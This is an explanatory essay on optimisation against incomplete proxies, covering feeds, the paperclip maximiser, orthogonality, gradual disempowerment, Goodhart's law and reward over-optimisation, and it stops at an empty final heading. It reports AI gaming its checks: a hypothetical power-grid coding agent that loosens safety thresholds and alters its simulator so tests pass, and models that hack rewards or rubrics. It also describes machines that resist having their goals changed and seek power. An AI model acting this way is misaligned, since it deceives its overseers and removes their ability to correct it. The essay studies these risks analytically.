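# Optimisation without human purpose: from paperclip thought experiments to gradual disempowerment

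## What is the worry about optimisation without human purpose?

The worry is that a system built to increase one measure can destroy things people value, even if neither the system nor anyone behind it intends harm. Philosophers and computer scientists have described this worry in several ways. The best-known version, from the early 2000s, is a thought experiment about a machine that turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. In later versions, which need no such machine, firms, governments and media companies hand one task after another to AI systems, largely because their competitors are doing so, until people no longer control the institutions they live under.

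The worry is that a system will optimise a measure that omits things people value. Past some point, the system can raise the measure further only by using those things up, or it neglects them because attending to them would not raise the measure. None of this requires ill will in the machine or its makers, so looking for ill will would miss the problem. People lose more when the system is better at its job, because a clumsy system leaves most of the world as it was.

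### A feed that maximises viewing time

Video platforms are the clearest everyday example. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the feed of one of China's largest short-video apps, which has more than 400 million daily users. When someone swipes for more, software narrows billions of videos to several million candidates. It predicts how long that viewer would watch each one and whether they would like or share it, combines the weighted predictions into one score, and sends the ten or twenty highest-scoring videos to the phone. The platform sets the weights to suit its business goals. Its income from advertising, gifts to live-streamers and sales commissions depends on how much people use the app, so it cares most about total use.

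Optimisation, in the sense that matters here, is a search among possible actions or designs for the one that scores highest on some measure. The measure is the objective: whatever its makers, its training or its surroundings push a system to increase. To keep things simple, take a feed whose whole objective is viewing time. It is one in the morning, and the software has two line-ups to choose from. One would hold the viewer for another forty minutes. The other would hold them for ten, after which they would put the phone down and sleep. The software picks the forty minutes. It needs no information about sleep to do so, and supplying that information would change nothing, because sleep has no place in the score. (If tired viewers watched less the next day, and the software looked that far ahead, sleep would begin to count, but only as a route to more viewing.)

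Video companies use viewing time as a proxy for things they cannot log directly, such as interest or satisfaction. YouTube has tried several proxies. Its suggestions at first favoured videos that drew clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to time watched, and told video makers in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* that when people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". In a later post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, it conceded that "not all watchtime is equal", giving the example of someone who spends a night on random videos when they could have been learning a language. YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five. Most people skip the survey, so the company trained a model to predict the ratings they would have given. The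 predicted rating is a proxy for a real one, which is itself a proxy for what the viewer got out of the video. Social Media Today's *YouTube Provides New Overview of How Its Video Recommendation Systems Work* gives the latest aim as "long-term satisfaction, so viewers keep coming back", which combines the viewer's interest with the company's. Whether watch time was ever a good guide to satisfaction is still an open research question, according to *Agentic AI* (2026).

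The Chinese platform did once try to encourage sleep. For a week in spring 2022, between one and five in the morning, it slightly raised the ranking scores of clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to bed. The change applied to a random tenth of users, each of whom received at most one boosted clip. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75 per cent compared with everyone else, and was still 3.6 per cent higher eight weeks after the campaign. These users' feeds also had a slightly larger share of games and a smaller share of books and current affairs. Luo and colleagues explain that the software had been underestimating some viewers' taste for celebrity clips, and that fresh data from the reminders shifted the feed towards related material.

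They see this as both better matching and a campaign that backfired. The first reading is reasonable, since viewers got more of what they turned out to watch. But the results are in hours and shares of the feed, which don't distinguish a viewer who enjoyed the extra time from one who later regretted it.

Researchers describe that difference as one between stated preferences, which are what users say they want, and revealed preferences, which are what their behaviour suggests they want (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*). An objective based on clicks and minutes captures only revealed preferences. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking selected for each of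 806 users with the ten most recent tweets from accounts those users followed. The ranking selected tweets that were angrier and more hostile towards the other political side, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected.

A proxy does not always diverge from the value it stands for, though. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports experiments in which re-ranking feeds for social goals cut the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but raised it on X. YouTube found that demoting tabloid-style videos increased watch time by half a per cent over two and a half months. The general argument requires only that proxy and value diverge in some cases, and that the system keeps optimising for the proxy when they do.

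*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) calls this sort of mismatch "functional, not intended", meaning that the software works as designed, but on signals that diverge from what people value. The argument about optimisation concerns how harm comes about, and it does not excuse anyone responsible. A jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing addictive services, and a California judge refused to overturn the verdict in June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

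### Goals and alignment

A feed does little more than rank clips, but much of the literature concerns agents, which are systems that plan and act over time. It distinguishes an agent's final goals, which it wants for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which it wants only as a means to the final ones. ("Wants" here describes what the agent's behaviour steers towards and implies nothing about machine feelings.) Suppose an agent took over from the ranking software, with viewing time as its final goal and the ability to plan months ahead. More servers, more personal data and the defeat of a law limiting night-time use would all help it, but it would want them only as ways to increase viewing time. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, summarises the classic fear that a highly capable AI might harm people "not out of malice, but as instrumental steps" towards its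 programmed objective.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system or an institution produces what people want. Many AI researchers use the word more narrowly, to mean intent alignment. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the standard definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018): an AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition covers the AI's motives, not its knowledge or competence. If an assistant buys someone apples because it wrongly believes they prefer apples to oranges, it is still aligned.

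Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise", and the word "trying" is part of the problem. He thought that an AI system does not necessarily try to achieve the objective its developers trained it on, just as humans mostly aim at things other than reproductive fitness, which evolution optimised them for. A developer can therefore go wrong by choosing a bad objective, or by choosing a good one and ending up with a system that pursues something else.

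"What H wants" raises a different difficulty, because it depends on who H is. If H is the operator, here the video company, the feed does what H wants by raising viewing time. It serves a viewer who meant to be asleep by midnight less well. An AI system can satisfy the narrow definition while the arrangement around it, of company, advertisers and software, fails the broad one. Most of the disagreement between older and newer versions of the worry is about how much weight to give that possibility.

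### One agent or many

In the single-agent version, one very capable AI system has the wrong final goal. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give the starkest current statement of this worry in *The Problem*, which presents the view of researchers at MIRI, an organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI. They argue that AI progress will not stop at human ability, and they expect superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, to follow quickly once systems match human generality. They think such an AI would very likely be goal-oriented and very likely have the wrong goals, and they expect that building it with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The AI itself is the optimiser here, and the danger comes from its seeking power, since resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal it might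 have. Kasirzadeh calls this "decisive" risk, meaning risk from abrupt, large-scale events.

In the competitive version of the feed example, the company's own staff dislike the late nights. They could show posts in roughly the order people made them. Meta tested something close to that in 2020, and time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram, according to *Bonsai* (2025). A company that accepts such a loss when its rivals do not gives up income that the rivals can spend on growing. Reddit used a fairly simple ranking for years but eventually adopted engagement-based personalisation too. This is selection pressure, the tendency of competition to spread whatever survives and grows, whether or not anyone values it. The software optimises for the firm, but the firm is itself under pressure from the market, and making the software perfectly obedient would not remove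 that pressure.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this picture from feeds to the economy, culture and the state. It defines gradual disempowerment as a lasting loss of human influence through many small replacements of people by AI, and argues that this could happen "without any coordinated power-seeking". In its own *Gradual disempowerment*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours sketches how this could happen. A financial firm deploys AI systems that trade better than its human traders. It prospers, and its competitors copy it. Some time later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI's advice and the share price plummets, because the AI had the better strategy. Government officials find that they no longer understand the systems running key services well enough to change them. Throughout, the AI systems follow human directions and advance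 proxies for success that do not quite match what is good for people.

So a power-seeking AI is central to the single-agent version and optional in the competitive one. The speeds differ too, although "gradual" rules out a sudden leap without specifying a number of years. People lose control in many steps, each taken for a sensible local reason, and there need not be an identifiable day on which they lose it. Kasirzadeh describes a related idea, "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller AI-driven disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a collapse, and the economy could grow throughout.

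The two versions of the worry also call for different work. If the problem is one agent's goals, the task is to give AI systems the right goals or not to build the dangerous ones. Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient", and they want research and policy aimed at institutions and incentives as well. The two worries are compatible. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats keeping control as a problem in two phases, in which people must first avoid losing control outright and then find a way to retain effective control while AI outperforms them by a growing margin in nearly everything.

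### Why the question is live in late 2026

For most of its history, this worry was about machines that did not exist. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which matters for both versions of the worry. The single agent would have to plan and act over long periods, and firms can now choose to give AI a whole day's work, which they could not do when software could only rank video clips or complete sentences.

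Gradual disempowerment, the slow version of the worry, is also discussed outside the specialist literature. On 19 October 2026 CBS News published Shaun Raviv's article *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. It opens with the almost daily release of new AI assistants by companies such as Meta, Google and OpenAI, and quotes a researcher who called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". 80,000 Hours, which lists it as a problem people might devote a career to, says it feels "very uncertain" how likely the various scenarios are, and finds them hard to separate from the risk of AI systems that seek power.

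## Where did the paperclip maximiser come from, and what was it meant to show?

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximise output. The factory keeps making bottles nobody will buy, and the unsold stock bankrupts the owner before he learns that production should have stopped six months earlier.

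Wiener argued that people could lose control of their machines, contrary to the common belief that a machine can only put out what people put in. Draughts programs could already beat the people who wrote them after ten to twenty hours of practice, and such machines worked much faster than people could follow. Wiener wrote that if nobody can step in before a machine finishes, its makers need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". His most serious example was a machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the game's scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine could choose a course that won on points but destroyed the country.

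The machines Wiener described do damage because their objective is a poor copy of what people want, and because the people in charge find out too late. They do not resist anyone, and the idea of a machine that acts to keep its objective came later.

Writers usually credit Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, with an example on a larger scale. An AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers, finds its computers too slow and takes over the Earth's resources to build more. The attribution is uncertain. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in the 2003 edition of their standard AI textbook that Minsky "once suggested" the idea, and the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that it "possibly originates" with him.

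Minsky (1984) certainly published a more general warning. In the "Society of Mind" version of his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, he argued that the more freedom people give a servant to choose the means, the more they risk discovering too late that it misread their goals. He worried most about programs that make themselves more powerful, because "the slightest accident of careless design" could then lead them to put their own goals ahead of ours.

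The Riemann story was in circulation by 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (which later became MIRI), analysed it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He saw two ways it could happen. An AI with good overall goals might treat the proof as one task among many and fail to notice that pursuing it would kill everyone. Yudkowsky thought this would become less likely as AI became more intelligent, and he expected smaller mistakes of the same kind to appear in the laboratory first. Alternatively, programmers might make the proof the AI's only final goal, leaving out their own reasons for wanting it, including the need for somebody to be alive to read it. He wrote that this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". In an April 2001 exchange with John Marlow, *Re: Singurapture*, he dismissed the scenario as implausible for the kind of AI he was proposing.

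### Who thought of the paperclips?

The earliest surviving mention of the paperclip maximiser is in a message that Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical future technology. He wrote that the hostile AIs he had in mind would have none of the qualities another member hoped for except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He did not explain how such a machine might come about.

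That summer Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, presented a paper with the same example at a conference in Baden-Baden, which ran from 28 July to 2 August. The paper was on his website by 5 August. Yudkowsky's message is almost five months older than the first public record of Bostrom's paper. But Bostrom may well have drafted the paper before March, since people write conference papers months in advance. The two men had also been arguing about superintelligence by email since at least 1998, so either could have picked up the example from the other in an unrecorded conversation. Bostrom cites Yudkowsky on other points but credits nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky believes that he wrote a still earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but there is no public sign that anyone has.

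### What Bostrom wrote

Bostrom (2003) gives the paperclips very little space in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a paper of about six pages that he describes as a "cartoonish sketch". The example first appears in a list of ways a superintelligence would differ from ordinary technology, one of which is that it need not have human motives. Its highest goal might be to serve humanity, and it might feel no urge to rebel, but it could equally have a "sole goal" that is "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible. It would then resist "with all its might" any attempt to change that goal.

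Bostrom returns to the paperclips when he discusses what could go wrong. Well-meaning programmers make "a big mistake" in designing the goal system, and the machine converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. The programmers cannot correct the mistake afterwards because the machine is too powerful. Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival, and that AI might go from roughly human level to superintelligence in days. The story therefore depends on assumptions about the machine's power as well as its goals. If the machine were weaker, or had equals with different goals, a silly goal would be a problem that people could fix.

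In the paper's next sentence, which gets much less attention, Bostrom writes that the same sort of mistake could "more subtly" produce a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable to us now but has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing. This world may have no factories and no deaths, and people might enter it willingly. It is closer than the paperclip scenario to the later worry about institutions that keep delivering what they measure while people lose their say. But the agent in Bostrom's story is still a single machine. His definition of superintelligence excludes corporations and the scientific community because they are not integrated enough to count as single intellects, and he wrote separately about what competition among many agents might do.

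### A goal chosen badly, or a goal nobody chose

In Bostrom's version, somebody specifies the wrong goal, which AI researchers now call a failure of outer alignment. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant to illustrate a failure of inner alignment, in which people give the AI one goal but its internal processes settle on another that seems completely arbitrary to a human. His account is in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site he founded.

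Suppose a company trains an AI to manage its warehouses, and rewards it whenever customers report that they are happy. Training strengthens whatever inner workings lead to rewarded behaviour, regardless of what those workings aim at. The AI might end up pursuing something that went along with happy customers in the warehouse but doesn't elsewhere. While the AI can do little more than move boxes, nobody notices the difference. Once it can rearrange matter at will, it looks for the most efficient way to get as much as possible of whatever it now pursues, and the result could be a vast number of tiny molecular shapes. In Yudkowsky's telling, these shapes merely happen to look like paperclips, and no one asked for them. He later preferred to call them "squiggles", because "paperclip" makes people think of a stationery firm giving careless orders.

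A better-written goal would help with the mistake Bostrom described, but even a perfectly written one might fail in Yudkowsky's version, because the AI never adopts it. Christiano's comparison of AI training with human evolution was about this gap between the goal people write and the goal the AI adopts. In 2003, Bostrom pictured designers who install a top goal directly. Developers today train their systems and then try to find out what goals the training produced, which makes Yudkowsky's failure the harder one to rule out.

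It is unclear whether Yudkowsky already meant this in 2003, because his March message fits either reading. Two years earlier, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he had attributed the Riemann disaster to programmers giving the machine the wrong final goal. He was suspicious of claims that bad goals would just "emerge", and wrote that anyone making such a claim should describe a specific, concrete scenario. He may have changed his mind by 2003. Both failures are possible, regardless of who first thought of the example.

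### Could a brilliant machine have a pointless goal?

Both versions assume that a machine could outdo every human scientist and still pursue nothing but paperclips, a premise many people resist. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called this the orthogonality thesis. Orthogonal axes meet at right angles, so moving along one leaves your position on the other unchanged. If one axis is intelligence and the other is all possible final goals, then according to the thesis, more or less every point on the graph represents a mind that could exist. The "more or less" allows for exceptions such as a mind too simple to represent a complicated goal.

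Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. This is narrower than wisdom, which makes his thesis much easier to defend. The thesis also has a hopeful side. Wiener had argued that no servant can be both completely intelligent and completely obedient, and pointed to clever Greek slaves who must have ended up running their Roman masters. If Bostrom is right, the comparison fails, because the slave had his own aims before he was enslaved, whereas a machine whose highest goal is to serve has no prior aims to return to.

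Yudkowsky had once taken the other side. In an email exchange in late 1998, Bostrom warned that superintelligences might not be moral if people built them wrongly. Yudkowsky replied that he hoped otherwise, and that he expected a well-built one to find the correct answers through "a tight chain of pure logic". He even thought it would be immoral to ensure that such machines were kind to humans. By December 2004, in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He blamed the mistake partly on years of arguing with relatives who told him that intelligence had nothing to do with goodness. He still thought they were wrong about people, but he had mistakenly applied the same reasoning to machines.

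The main objection to the thesis is still what Yudkowsky believed in 1998, that a truly intelligent agent would notice its goal was pointless and change it. Keith Henson gave an everyday version of this objection on the SL4 mailing list in February 2004, which survives in a reply by Yudkowsky (2004), *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*. Henson suggested that if the machine starts to think about what paperclips are for, it might switch from metal to plastic, move on to report covers, which do the job better, and then reconsider "the whole business of sticking papers together" and make magnetic storage instead.

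Henson's machine reasons well, but from a human starting point. People make paperclips to hold paper together, so a better way of storing documents gives them a reason to stop. Paperclips are the maximiser's final goal, so even if it learned everything about offices, it would use that knowledge only to make more paperclips.

Bostrom had given the general form of this reply in 2003. An agent judges each option by the goals it has when it chooses, and that includes the option of rewriting those goals. Suppose the paperclip machine considers becoming a machine that values poetry. It predicts that it would then write poems and neglect the factories. Its current goal counts against the change, because fewer paperclips would be made, so it declines. Bostrom illustrated the point with friendship. Someone who sets out to turn himself into a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend now. Bostrom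 mainly used the same reasoning to argue that a benevolent machine would stay benevolent.

Some philosophers raise a harder version of the objection, that certain goals are irrational whatever else the agent believes or wants. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, and many readers agree, but the man could still plan with great skill. If being fully rational means responding to objective reasons, then the paperclip machine is not fully rational, but it is no worse at planning how to turn planets into factories, and its planning is what makes it dangerous.

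A related objection relies on moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is to some extent moved not to do it. Yudkowsky put a list of claims to the economist Bryan Caplan in which the orthogonality thesis included the claim that internalism is false. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest too full of jargon to be sure. Yudkowsky seems to have asked for more than he needed, because internalism, if true, applies only to agents that make moral judgements. A machine could predict with perfect accuracy which acts people will call wrong without judging anything to be wrong itself.

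These replies show that a pointless goal and great intelligence can go together. The argument that such a goal would last is weaker, because it covers only deliberate changes. A system's goal could still drift by accident or as a side effect of further training. The argument also applies only to an agent with a clear top goal. Bostrom admitted that humans, with their competing drives and ideals, may have no such goal, and that the reasoning "need not apply" to us. He thought this a good reason to build superintelligence with an explicit goal structure. Developers have not followed that advice, so how far the argument applies to the AI they build depends on the inner workings of trained systems, which philosophy cannot determine.

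### From possible to likely

The paperclip maximiser is a counterexample to something many people assume, that any machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to be safe. Because that assumption covers every such machine, one coherent exception is enough to refute it, however rare paperclip maximisers would be.

In a note to *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom explains that the orthogonality thesis means only that almost any pairing of goal and intelligence is logically possible. It does not follow that anyone could easily give a superintelligent agent a particular goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of humans. Two people can therefore accept the thesis in full and still disagree about whether AI trained on human writing and human feedback will end up with roughly human concerns or almost any other goal. Their disagreement is about the effects of training, and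 the paperclip thought experiment is not evidence for either view.

The LessWrong entry takes the pessimistic side, saying that human values are unlikely to arise on their own in a generic optimisation process and that even small departures from them could mean losing most of what people care about. A footnote allows that minds might in fact tend towards moral values. Both pessimistic claims go well beyond the thought experiment and need their own support. The step from an odd goal to a dangerous agent also needs separate support, and for this Bostrom relied on a second thesis, that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means.

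Bostrom did not treat the paperclips as a forecast in 2003 either. He ended his paper by arguing that humanity would probably face less risk overall if it built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because such a machine could protect people from other dangers, including weapons based on advanced nanotechnology.

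## How can pursuing one measure destroy things it leaves out?

When two goods depend on the same land, money or hours and a system's objective counts only one of them, the system can raise its score by using up what the other needs. A late-night video feed, for example, gains viewing time by taking hours from sleep. A system can ruin things people value in this way without planning ahead, seeking power or resisting anyone.

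Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in play, a system optimising it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Those variables may include something people care about. Russell's statement doesn't specify when this happens or how bad it gets, but a mathematical model gives a fairly precise answer.

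### Twelve hectares and four uses

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes, and a person is better off with more of any of them. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person acts through a robot whose objective, the proxy, depends on some of the attributes and omits at least one. The robot has no other aim, and it changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

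Suppose a town has twelve hectares of land, and software allots them to shops, offices, parks and playing fields. The value of each use to residents is the square root of its area, so the first hectare of park adds more value than the fifth. Total value is the sum of the four square roots, but the software's proxy for this total counts only shops and offices. At the start, each use has two hectares and the other four are unused.

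| Stage | Shops, offices, parks, fields | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| Idle land used | 4, 4, 2, 2 | 4.00 | 6.83 |
| One hectare taken from parks and one from fields | 5, 5, 1, 1 | 4.47 | 6.47 |
| Full optimisation | 6, 6, 0, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

Raising the score helps residents at first, because using the idle land brings the town close to the best possible plan, which has three hectares for each use and a value of 6.93. After that, every gain in the score leaves residents worse off, although a council that watched only the score would see steady progress.

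Most of the damage comes at the end. The loss from taking the first hectare from parks and from fields is 0.36, and the loss from taking the second is 1.57. Residents stay better off than at the start until parks and fields have each shrunk to about a sixth of a hectare, so a trial that ended before then would look like a success.

### When the harm has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If some park remained, the robot could raise its score by building shops on a small part of it, so the state would not be final. This argument holds for any search method.

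This need not be a disaster, because the floor might be comfortable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is one. Pick any level of well-being, as low as you like. Optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually push people below that level if two conditions hold:

- No trade-off stays worthwhile for ever. If the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either physically impossible or worse than the chosen level. (Formally, for every level *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact, meaning closed and bounded.)
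- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor, so that things get bad before it stops falling.

Without the first condition there is no such guarantee, because one could construct an incomplete proxy that a robot can push to its limit while people keep returning to a decent life.

The town shows what each condition does. If residents valued every hectare equally whatever its use, twelve hectares of shops and offices would be worth twelve, up from eight at the start, and the software would do no harm. If a by-law protected one hectare of park and one of playing field, the software would have to stop at (5, 5, 1, 1), which is still better than the start. Since no use can shrink below zero hectares, the town's value never drops below 4.90. Losses can be unlimited only if something can keep getting worse, as debt or pollution can.

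The first condition is easy to believe, since no number of shops can make up for a lack of air. Whether the second holds varies from case to case. Laws, other people's property and the robot's own weakness all limit how far it can reduce the things its measure leaves out, and the theorem includes no estimate of how long it would take to reach those limits.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Fully optimising the feed for any two of these leaves people worse off than they were under the simple ranking it started with.

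*AGI is likely to be cautious* objects to Russell's claim, arguing that a system will go to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. Uncertainty does give an agent a reason to avoid drastic steps that might lower its score, but this caution protects only what affects the score. If the town's software can't predict exactly how much rent a new shop will bring in, it still has no reason to spare a park unless it calculates that the park might attract shoppers.

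### How complete would the measure have to be?

Designers could add parks to the score, and they can usually correct a particular failure once they have seen it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much designers would have to specify in advance to avoid every catastrophic failure. They consider a highly capable agent that has full knowledge of its environment and pursues an objective that depends only on outcomes and is fixed by the designer at the outset.

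Their main theorem sets a minimum on how many bits of information about people's preferences such an objective must contain to be safe. Roughly, the minimum is the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the agent needs as fallbacks. It needs fallbacks because most outcomes a designer could name in advance will turn out to be unattainable. If the agent could attain any given outcome only one time in a million, the designer would have to supply about a million safe outcomes.

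One example is a coding agent that runs a power company's software and is scored on the number of outages and on regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. Then it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The danger in this example comes from the agent's competence. An agent acting at random would be safe, because its code would never be accepted and it could hardly make these changes.

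The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. People's preferences are more regular, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to clusters of similar outcomes and argue that the agent would still need a huge number of fallbacks, but the extension covers only an extreme, simplified kind of similarity. The result is a good reason to distrust objectives that nobody can revise, but a poor guide to how many bits a real system would need.

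A measure can also be nearly right and still fail badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a large prize by passing through an intermediate state, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Suppose the proxy also gives the agent a twentieth of the prize for each moment it spends in the intermediate state. The agent then scores highest on the proxy by staying there for ever and never winning the prize.

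### Goodhart's law

People who manage by numbers knew about this problem long before AI researchers did. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once someone relies on it to control things. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law from Goodhart through a rewording by Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern, who made it famous.

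*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure that the law covers. MIRI's *New paper* (2018) illustrates them with a coach who uses height as a proxy for basketball ability.

- In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest scores also picks for noise. A random person seven feet tall is probably a worse player than the best player, who is 6 ft 3.
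- In the extremal variant, very high scores occur in unusual conditions where the old relationship fails. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 ft 11, needed leg braces to walk.
- In the causal variant, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal, or the reverse. A person who notices that good players are tall might take up basketball in order to grow.
- In the adversarial variant, other people manipulate the proxy for their own ends, as when aspiring professionals lie about their height.

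The town example is closest to the extremal case. Counting shops and offices was a tolerable guide while the town still had parks, and nobody chose that measure with a town without parks in mind.

How much harm comes from pursuing a measure depends partly on how large its errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. If the error follows a normal distribution, a high score is still a sign of quality, though a weaker one than it appears. If huge errors are common enough (a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's), then among the top-scoring options a higher score goes with a worse result. Experiments are needed to find out which kind of error a trained AI system produces.

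### Experiments on learned rewards

Chatbot developers face a measurable form of this problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, using those scores as a proxy for people's judgement.

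Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), working at OpenAI, made the first careful measurements of what happens when a model is optimised against a proxy, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on those scores, then optimised against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell.

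For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*). Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a statistical measure of how far the model's answers have moved from its original ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks when *d* reaches α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value when *d* is twice that. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for *n* up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores.

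They also showed that independent, normally distributed noise could not explain the fall, because with such noise the gold score would keep rising with the proxy, just more slowly. Either the errors were distributed differently or another variant of Goodhart's law was at work.

Later work has found the same pattern well beyond the original set-up. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls it remarkably consistent across model sizes and alignment methods, including methods with no separate reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says users see it in models that are too wordy, too flattering or too rigid.

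Many developers now score answers with a rubric, a written list of criteria that another AI model checks one by one. Models can still learn to game these criteria, even though they are explicit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics, using a cheap AI judge to score the answers. Every twenty steps, a stronger judge that cost twenty times as much graded answers to questions from separate test sets. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

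The stronger judge is also an AI model and has its own faults. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias would shift all its scores by the same amount, so it could not make them fall while the other judge's rose. A bias that changed with the answers could, so they looked for other evidence to rule it out. They found that the model being trained had drifted towards template-like answers, which suggests that the gaming was real.

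*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple explanation for this by treating a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Random noise doesn't push training in a consistent direction, but a bias towards long answers rewards length at every step. The model therefore keeps making its answers longer even after quality has stopped improving.

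In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they could not find a clean rule. The main revision to their results, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), derives one: the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. When *K* is small, too little optimisation limits the gain. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, the data can support no further improvement, and raising *K* further risks over-optimisation.

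The rule fitted well in tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy model, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than its flatness. Over that range the data grew 500-fold, while √log *M* grew by about 40 per cent. More feedback lets developers optimise harder without harm, but each further step requires far more feedback than the last. It also matters which answers the feedback covers. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the proxy's accuracy on the very best answers is what counts, because optimisation ends up there.

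These experiments support the rise and fall in the town example. They are weaker evidence for unlimited harm, because the losses were some points on a test, the cause was mostly error in the proxy, and no shared resource was obviously used up.

### What the remedies fix

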